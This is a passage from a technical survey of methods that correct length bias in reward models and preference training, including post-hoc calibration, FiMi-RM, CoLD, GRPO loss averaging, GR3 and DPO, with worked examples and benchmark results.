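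The scores don't reveal how they divide into these two parts, so the calibration takes the average score at each length as the bonus, up to a constant. It estimates this average with locally weighted regression, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points:

1. Collect a batch of answers with their lengths and scores. This needs no human labels.
2. For each answer, take a fixed share of the batch, made up of the answers closest to it in length. Weight each of these by $\big(1-(d/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$, where $d$ is its difference in length and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such difference in the group. Fit a straight line of score against length, and read off its value at the original answer's length.
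3. Give less weight to answers whose scores are far from the curve, and fit again. Repeating this a few times stops a handful of odd scores from bending the curve.
4. Subtract the fitted value from each answer's score.

Suppose a batch contains only five answers, and each fit uses the four nearest, counting the answer itself. After steps 1, 2 and 4, the invented scores below become:

| Length in characters | Original score | Fitted value | Calibrated score |
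|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 1.41 | −0.31 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.1 | 2.15 | −0.05 |

For the 300-character answer, the weights are 1 for the answer itself, 0.67 for each neighbour 100 characters away, and 0 for the one 200 characters away. Its fitted value is $(1.5 + 0.67 \times 0.5 + 0.67 \times 1.1)/2.34 = 1.10$. This answer originally ranked third but now ranks first because it scored well above what is usual for its length. The longest answer drops from first to third. In a real batch of thousands, a single answer has hardly any effect on its own fitted value. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

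### Does quality vary with length?

The calibration rests on three assumptions:

- On average, true quality does not vary with length.
- The batch contains enough answers near every length.
- The bonus changes gradually as length changes.

The last two cause little trouble. On RewardBench, the average gain was between 2.7 and 3.0 points whether each local fit used 10% of the answers or all of them. A batch of about 150 answer pairs improved accuracy as much as one ten times as large.

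The first assumption is much stronger. It is close to ODIN's rule that quality has no correlation with length, and it has the same drawback.

The curve is also fitted to answers pooled from different prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts, like the pooled correlations described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues report a 2026 re-test in which the calibration nearly removed the correlation between length and reward across prompts but slightly strengthened it among answers to the same prompt. If the batch contains answers from many models, and the stronger models write more, the estimated length bonus will also include some of the effect of their strength. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, the calibration has no separate term for each model's strength.

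The researchers accept that the first assumption can fail, for example when prompts ask for brevity, so they multiply the fitted value by a calibration constant, $\gamma$, before subtracting it. A $\gamma$ of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a $\gamma$ of 1 subtracts the whole fitted value. A developer can therefore keep part of the bonus, but can't tell from the scores how much of it the longer answers deserve.

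### Results on RewardBench and AlpacaEval

The main test used 33 reward models and the first version of RewardBench, whose 2,985 answer pairs each have a known better answer. The table shows how many points each correction added to the benchmark score, which is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Correction | Average gain | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.001 per character | 2.18 | −1.76 | +5.97 |
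| Subtracting a simple local average | 2.29 | −2.73 | +8.34 |
| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 | −1.03 | +9.01 |
| Penalty followed by regression | 3.11 | −1.02 | +9.22 |

The paper's main reported gain of 3.11 points therefore comes from the combined method. Four models got worse with that method, and five got worse with the regression alone. It is odd that the results differ, because fitting straight lines to the penalised scores should absorb a penalty proportional to length and give the same calibrated scores as the regression alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

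The fixed penalty is also a weak baseline, because reward models use very different scales. Eurus-RM-7b gives scores in the hundreds, so a penalty of 0.001 per character has almost no effect on it. When the researchers put all the models' scores on a common scale and tried several penalty strengths, the best average gain was 2.75 points, close to the regression's 2.93. Much of the regression's advantage therefore seems to come from adapting to each model's scale. But the penalty needed tuning to reach that gain, while the regression worked about equally well across a wide range of settings.

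Corrections that favour shorter answers also score better on RewardBench because its better answers are more often the shorter ones. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% overall and 90% in the hardest chat category. As a result, the best $\gamma$ was 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated bonus. Some of the reported gain may not carry over to data where the better answer is just as often the longer one.

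The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. This was almost bound to happen, because the researchers measured it on the same answers they had used to fit the curve. A more informative result is that the calibration reversed few verdicts for reward models with little length bias and many for those with a lot.

In a second test, eight reward models with a strong length bias ranked 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. The rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues had used ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 before calibration and from 0.91 to 0.97 after it. Against a later Arena ranking, from August 2024, calibration raised the correlation for six of the reward models and lowered it for two.

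### Training on calibrated scores

Calibrated scores can also be used to choose preference pairs for DPO. The researchers took about 60,000 prompts, each with five answers written by the model they were going to train. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. DPO then trained the model on these pairs. Because DPO uses no reward model during training, the calibration could affect the trained model only through the choice of pairs.

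They did this with two policies, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the average length in characters.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Length penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9%, 1,967 | 41.8%, 2,404 | 50.0%, 1,989 | 51.4%, 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 23.9%, 1,967 | 41.0%, 2,438 | 48.4%, 1,996 | 50.5%, 1,858 |
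| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0%, 1,521 | 62.8%, 2,365 | 67.5%, 1,491 | 69.5%, 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0%, 1,521 | 63.2%, 2,106 | 66.3%, 1,426 | 70.5%, 1,780 |

Calibration raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original scores, but by only 1 to 4 points over the simple penalty. With Gemma, the calibrated policies wrote longer answers than the penalised ones and still had higher win rates, so calibration did more than shorten answers. The paper doesn't report raw win rates for these policies, so the comparison relies on AlpacaEval's own length correction.

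DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Calibration recovered between 0.9 and 3.0 points of this loss, though all the policies still scored lower than before DPO.

Intermediate values of $\gamma$ mostly gave intermediate results. For Llama with FsfairX, a $\gamma$ of 0.6 produced answers of 2,194 characters and a win rate of 48.1%. The full correction had the highest win rate in all four combinations.

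In these experiments, the answers were fixed before training began. In PPO or GRPO, the policy's answers keep changing, so a curve fitted at the start could go out of date, just as a fixed penalty could. A developer would probably have to refit the curve during training, which these experiments didn't test.

### Learning the curve while training the reward model

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included. They then train a small second network, which receives only an answer's token count, to predict the reward model's score. In the last stage, the two networks take turns, eight steps at a time:

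$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

Here $\hat r$ is the small network's prediction, $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Throughout training, the small network learns to predict the score from length, and the reward model learns to make that prediction fail while still ranking the preference pairs correctly.

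This can remove patterns that ODIN's correlation loss would miss. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between score and length is zero, although length predicts the score perfectly. The small network can learn this pattern, and the reward model then has to unlearn it. Zhao and colleagues describe the earlier corrections as linear, which is true of a length penalty, but the local regression in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* can also fit a curve.

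The curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in places falls slightly. If other reward models behave similarly, a fixed penalty per token that suits short answers will be too high for long ones. However, the curve comes from a single collection of Anthropic dialogues, and the turning point could easily be different for other kinds of prompt.

On held-out pairs, a FiMi-RM reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B picked the answer people had preferred 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was less accurate than the ordinary model where people had preferred the longer answer (73.6% against 80.7%) and more accurate where they had preferred the shorter one (65.7% against 56.9%). Judging from these figures, it picked the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, close to the 58% in which people had preferred it, while the ordinary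 model did so in about 65%.

Zhao and colleagues then had each reward model relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. With the Qwen model, FiMi-RM's labels cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174. The raw win rate against the fine-tuned model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, and the length-controlled rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. With Gemma 2 9B, both rates rose by about two points, and the answers were again much shorter. A higher raw win rate with shorter answers is good evidence of real improvement, since GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test PPO, and they leave open whether human preferences should be independent of length.

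### Correcting scores for reasoning steps

*CoLD* deals with the same bias in models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The researchers lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having a language model reword them at greater length. The longer versions tended to get higher scores.

CoLD combines a length penalty with a second network, the bias estimator, which learns to capture wordiness as well as length. For a step $x$, the corrected score is

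$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,s(x) - c\,s(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x) = \big(r(x)-c\big)\,s(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the original score, $s(x)$ is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell(x)$ is the number of tokens, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are strengths that the developer chooses. The estimator receives its input with random noise added, as in Shen and colleagues' method. In joint training, one loss pushes $r$ towards having no correlation with length, another pushes the estimator towards a strong one, and a third keeps the product $r \cdot s$ in line with labels of which steps are correct.

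In the second form of the equation, a larger bias estimate lowers the corrected score only when $r(x)$ is below $c$. This is a weakness, because when $r(x)$ is above $c$, a larger estimate raises the score and only the penalty still discourages length.

In the main test, Llama 3 70B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. Averaged over two sets of problems, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. Accuracy was 58.2% with the penalty alone and 60.7% with joint training alone, so most of the gain came from the learned part. Joint training alone shortened the chosen solutions by 17%, so much of the shortening came from the penalty.

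The same experiment is a hard test of the assumption behind post-hoc calibration. Locally weighted regression lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 39.0% on MATH500 and from 71.0% to 69.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. It also lowered accuracy on both sets when each of two smaller models wrote the solutions. One likely reason is that very short steps often leave out necessary reasoning, so length and correctness are related, and subtracting the average score at each length removes useful information. Calibration was a rival method in this experiment, and its designers had developed it for whole answers, not single steps.

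### Estimating the bonus among equally correct answers

If some answers are known to be correct, one can measure the effect of length separately from that of correctness. *Unlocking the Critic* estimates the length trend separately among correct and incorrect answers, and subtracts only the trend within each group. Suppose correct answers average 300 tokens and score 1, incorrect ones average 200 tokens and score 0, and length makes no difference within either group. A single curve fitted to all the answers would rise with length, so subtracting it would shrink the correct answers' advantage. Two separate curves would be flat, so subtracting them would leave the scores unchanged. However, this method doesn't guarantee that the reward will be neutral to length in training. With the full correction, the policy's answers still became a third longer.

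Fein and colleagues also hold correctness fixed, but they remove length from the reward model's internal representation of the answer. They start with pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one wordy, and record the list of numbers, $h$, that the network passes to its final scoring layer. Subtracting the average $h$ of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones, and rescaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. This is the linear probe. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

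$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum, $r = w^{\top}h$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - (w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

This correction also subtracts from the reward, but the amount is the wordiness the network detects in the answer, $p^{\top}h$, multiplied by how much the scoring layer rewards wordiness, $w^{\top}p$. For example, if $p^{\top}h$ is 5 for a wordy answer and 2 for a concise one, and $w^{\top}p$ is 0.2, the wordy answer loses 1.0 points and the concise one loses 0.4. If the reward model penalises wordiness, $w^{\top}p$ is negative and the correction raises the wordy answer's score.

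This explains why the correction did not lower the correlation between score and length for the newer reward models in the RewardBench 2 result from the previous section. Fein and colleagues consider a slight rise in that correlation appropriate for models that had been penalising wordiness. For the old DeBERTa model, which favours long answers, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

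A single direction seems to hold most of the information about wordiness, at least on mathematics problems. Before Fein and colleagues removed that direction, a simple classifier could tell wordy from concise answers almost perfectly in four of the five models. Afterwards, it did little better than chance in some models, though it still worked fairly well in the smallest Skywork model.

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so Fein and colleagues had to build the direction differently for AlpacaEval. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and compared the two longest with the two shortest. Those answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction may also represent useful detail. Removing it could then lower the scores of answers that are long for a good reason.

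## What happens when a reward or a loss is divided by length?

In reinforcement learning, length normalisation can mean dividing an answer's reward by its number of tokens, or averaging the training loss over those tokens. Neither reliably controls length. Reward per token can favour short or long answers, depending on a constant added to the reward that preference data do not determine. Averaging the loss, as standard GRPO does, weakens the correction for long bad answers. GR3, a newer method, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length. It has kept answers short without lowering their measured quality, but it needs a reward with a meaningful zero.

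### Reward per token depends on an arbitrary zero

Suppose a reward model gives a 50-token answer a score of 2 and a 100-token answer to the same prompt a score of 3. Divided by length, the scores are 0.04 and 0.03 per token, so the short answer ranks higher. Subtracting 4 from both original scores makes them −2 and −1, or −0.04 and −0.01 per token, so the long answer now ranks higher.

Preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Two reward models that differ by such a constant fit the same preferences equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Yet once their scores are divided by length, the two models can train policies in opposite directions.

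Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes the reward per token to

$$\frac{r + c}{L} = \frac{r}{L} + \frac{c}{L}.$$

The extra term favours short answers if $c$ is positive and long ones if it is negative. In the example, the two answers tie at $c = -1$. Because $c$ can differ between prompts, the same reward model may favour short answers to one prompt and long answers to another.

The effect on the policy can be large. A constant added to an ordinary reward cancels in the formula for the optimal policy, but $c/L$ does not. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy for the original scores writes the short answer 2.7 times as often as the long one. After the subtraction, it writes the long answer 20 times as often as the short one.

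A charge of $\alpha$ per token avoids this problem, because the constant still cancels. When the reward comes from a rule, the developer chooses the zero, and the choice matters. If a wrong answer earns −1, as in *DAPO*, it gets −0.001 per token at 1,000 tokens and −0.0005 at 2,000, so a longer wrong answer does better. If wrong answers earn 0, their length makes no difference. (SimPO, a relative of DPO, also divides by length, but it divides an answer's log-probability, which has a fixed zero.)

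Subtracting the group's average score before dividing also removes the arbitrary constant. The average of 2 and 3 is 2.5, so the two answers have advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, or −0.01 and +0.005 per token. Raising or lowering both scores by 4 does not change these values. GRPO's loss averaging works much like this.

### Averaging the loss over each answer

GRPO applies its clipped objective token by token. Every token in answer $i$ gets that answer's advantage, $\hat A_i$, and the standard version averages first within each answer and then across the group of $G$ answers:

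$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The factor $1/L_i$ makes each token's weight equal to the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. With an advantage of −1, each token's weight is −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

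The standard policy gradient does not divide by length. It multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. If two answers have the same advantage and one is ten times as long, dividing each answer's term by its length therefore has the same effect as shrinking the longer answer's advantage to a tenth of the shorter one's.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how dividing by length makes training reinforce short correct answers more strongly than long ones and discourage long incorrect answers less strongly than short ones, so incorrect answers tend to get longer. When a reward model replaces the answer key, training reinforces answers that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. Whether an answer benefits from being short or long then depends on which other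 answers the policy sampled.

They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every training text has the same length, so dividing by it is harmless. Some of the growth in length seen with PPO may therefore come from the code rather than the reward.

The sign of the reward can matter in PPO too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO with an averaged loss and $\lambda < 1$, which weakens the final reward's influence on earlier tokens. With these settings, PPO favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The zero-point problem therefore recurs, although an accurate value network would probably absorb much of any constant added to the reward.

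Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the reward was similar but answers did not keep growing, and incorrect answers on the test problems were much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote longer answers with GRPO than with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes both the division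 by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the length division alone.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the explanation based on wrong answers. It compared two versions of a simpler method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers. The version that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the version that learned only from correct ones.

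But the same division can make answers shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2026) argue that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers rather than tokens, clipping removes more of the bad answers, so good answers dominate, and the division favours the short ones among them. In matched runs on a vision-language model, answers grew with GRPO and shrank with GSPO, though GSPO's answers grew when the training set included harder mathematics problems. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length cancels the division. In tests on two text models, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by up to 2.9 and 6.9 points over GSPO.

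### Giving every token the same weight

*DAPO* instead adds up the loss over all the tokens in the group and divides by their total number:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

*DAPO* replaces the per-answer average with a token-level loss, which gives a token the same weight whether its answer is short or long. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-answer average penalised too weakly. That average also limited what the policy could learn from good long answers. Adding the token-level loss to a recipe with three earlier improvements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* also reports more stable training and healthier growth in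 length.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that this average has its own bias. Suppose a group contains eight correct answers averaging 500 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and eight wrong ones averaging 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The advantages balance if every answer counts equally, but if every token does, the wrong answers have twice as much total weight. In training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong answers were consistently longer, and the loss drifted well above zero.

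Their alternative averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. The table gives the highest accuracy during training, then the final accuracy, both averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Average per answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
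| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Neither standard average was better in every setting. Averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging per answer gave higher final accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes the per-answer average more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger difference in length between correct and wrong answers, which makes the token average more harmful. The balanced version had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, though many of the differences are only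 about a point.

*Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, also found that whether the token-level or per-answer average works better depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the token-level average worked better when training started from the base model. The per-answer average worked better in most settings when training started from the finished assistant.

Dividing by length reduces the noise that long answers add to training. *VL Norm* (2025) found that the variance of an answer's gradient grows in proportion to its length. The paper proposes weights that reduce this variance without biasing the gradient.

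A better averaging method doesn't by itself lead to the best answer length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right when it was trained with the token-level average and no length penalty. With a length penalty that was stronger on easier problems, it wrote about 6,600 tokens per answer and got 24.7% right.

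Leaving out the division by length cannot correct a reward model that favours long answers. Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO does not divide by answer length, yet their chat model's answers doubled in length. If their code follows the formula, the reward model is a more likely cause of the increase than division by length.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li and colleagues developed GR3 (group relative reward rescaling) in 2026. It compares an answer's length $L_i$ with the average length $\bar L$ of the answers in its group:

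$$\hat R_i = R_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,L_i/\bar L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. An answer half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

Their main argument against additive penalties concerns how far each reward is from the group's average. Suppose the penalised reward is $R + \lambda S$, where $S$ is higher for shorter answers. GRPO subtracts the group average, leaving

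$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the averages of $R$ and $S$. The length term has the same weight, $\lambda$, however good or bad the answer is. If every answer in the group is worthless, $R - \mu_R$ is zero and the policy still learns to be brief. With multiplication, the result is

$$R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S).$$

Here the answer's reward multiplies the length term. If every reward is zero, the product is also zero, so the policy can't gain from making worthless answers shorter.

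The argument is weaker when the rewards are uninformative but not zero. Suppose every answer in a group has a reward of 0.3. The rescaled rewards then differ only because of length. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the 0.3, just as it cancels the strength of an additive penalty when every answer is correct. The pressure to be brief is therefore exactly as strong as with an additive penalty. Leaving out this division, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep the pressure proportional to the reward. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward, but that rule doesn't cover groups in which every answer is equally mediocre.

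GR3 also depends on where the reward's zero is. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the two answers from the start of this section, which score 2 at 50 tokens and 3 at 100, get rescaled rewards of 1.64 and 2.08, so the longer answer ranks higher. Adding 4 to both scores changes the rescaled rewards to 4.92 and 4.86, which reverses the ranking. Rescaling also moves negative scores toward zero, and does so more for longer answers, so a longer answer with a score of −2 would get a higher reward than a shorter one with the same score.

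Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the effect of an additive length penalty, but if the scores double, its coefficient $\alpha$ has to double too. A multiplicative correction doesn't need adjusting when the scores double, but it requires a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score can change how the responses rank.

For chat, Li and colleagues supply one by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

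$$R(x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Any constant cancels in the subtraction, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the reward between 0 and 1. This solves the zero-point problem. However, GR3 then depends on the choice of reference answer, because a weaker reference raises every reward and so changes how much length counts.

This transformation may also explain why an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133 was enough for chat. With that value, an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. When answers are about as good as the reference, one extra point from the reward model raises $R$ from 0.50 to 0.73, so the length factor hardly matters. But two answers that lead the reference by 7 and 8 points have rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9997, so the lower-scoring one wins if it is of average length and the other is twice as long. The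 penalty therefore becomes important only once the policy is scoring well. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that answers first grew and later became shorter during training.

Consider a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length. $\alpha$ is set to the largest value for which this answer's advantage is not negative in nearly all groups during a short trial. Some longer top-scoring answers can still have a negative advantage, as with additive penalties.

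### GR3's results

The chat experiments used a Skywork reward model and non-reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models. The table gives the score and average token count on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, and on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
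|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 50.2, 778 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 53.5, 1,670 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8, 1,178 tokens | 55.8, 765 tokens |

With Qwen3-8B, GR3 raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 15.6 points while the average answer grew by only seven tokens. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that gain, or why GR3 outscored plain GRPO, whose answers were twice as long. A preference for headings and lists could still have contributed, since the scores aren't corrected for formatting. Plain GRPO's results also depend heavily on the benchmark. With Qwen3-4B, it gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lost six on AlpacaEval.

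Li and colleagues also tested whether adding a length penalty only when the reward was above a threshold would give the same result. For rewards of 0 and 1, penalising only correct answers is mathematically the same as multiplying. For the chat rewards, every threshold they tried led to a lower reward than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than the original model's.

On mathematics, GR3 avoided the damage that Arora and Zanette's penalty did on easy problems. GR3 measures length against the group's average, which, unlike the standard deviation in their penalty, doesn't become tiny when all the answers are about equally long. On MATH500, GR3 scored 88.7% with 2,405 tokens per answer, while plain GRPO scored 87.2% with 5,788.

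GR3's shorter answers sometimes came with lower scores. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems, GR3 cut the average answer on LiveCodeBench from 10,956 tokens to 7,504, but its score was 41.6, slightly below plain GRPO's 42.4.

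## Why can these methods not be applied to DPO as they stand?

Most of the methods above change a reward model's scores or change how a policy learns from answers it has just sampled. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling, so during training there is no separate score to penalise and no new answer to filter. Developers can still change the pairs by balancing them, relabelling them or repeatedly collecting new ones from the policy. But relabelling requires a reward model, and collecting new pairs brings back much of the sampling that DPO avoids.

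### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, which turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns a policy back into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term looks like an obstacle, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. In that difference, it cancels:

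$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The final step puts this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

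Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning. It requires only the preference pairs and the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers in them.

The quantity that has taken the reward's place is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.11 and −0.07, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first is $\sigma(0.18)$, or 54%.

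The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The factor in front is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

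Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that has no effect. DPO therefore still fits a reward to people's choices, and if people favour longer answers, the implicit reward can pick up the same bias. In RLHF, a developer can correct the reward model after training it and before the policy learns from it. DPO leaves no interval for this correction because the policy and its reward are one network.

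### Which methods does this rule out?

Park and colleagues write that existing length regularisation methods do not transfer directly to DPO. They support this with a citation and do not examine each method. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same claim about several corrections to reward models, including ODIN's. The table lists what each method needs so that the claim can be checked.

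| Method | What it needs | Does DPO have it during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, reward scaling or reward clipping | A score to change before the policy learns from it | No |
| Correcting a reward model, or subtracting a fitted length curve | A separate reward model | No |
| Leaving out long answers | Answers sampled from the policy | No |
| Changing how GRPO averages its loss, or multiplying the reward by a length factor | Sampled answers and their scores | No |
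| Stronger KL penalty | A strength, $\beta$, and a divergence measured on sampled answers | Only $\beta$ |
| Balancing or adding to the data | Preference pairs | Yes |

The claim holds for most of these methods but not all. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Park and colleagues cite as the example, tested data balancing and a stronger KL penalty as well as changes to the score. The first two have counterparts in DPO, which also trains on preference data and uses $\beta$ to set the strength of its KL constraint.

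The first row holds even though the implicit reward is a score that anyone can calculate for any answer, because subtracting $\alpha L$ from it inside the loss would make answers longer. Training adjusts the policy until the quantity inside the loss fits the preferences. If that quantity is $\hat r - \alpha L$, then $\hat r$ has to rise by $\alpha L$ to give the same fit, and raising the implicit reward of long answers makes the policy more likely to write them. This can't happen in PPO, where the reward model is frozen and the policy cannot raise the score of a given answer. Park and colleagues instead put the penalty into the RLHF objective and derived the loss again, which gives a length term with the opposite sign.

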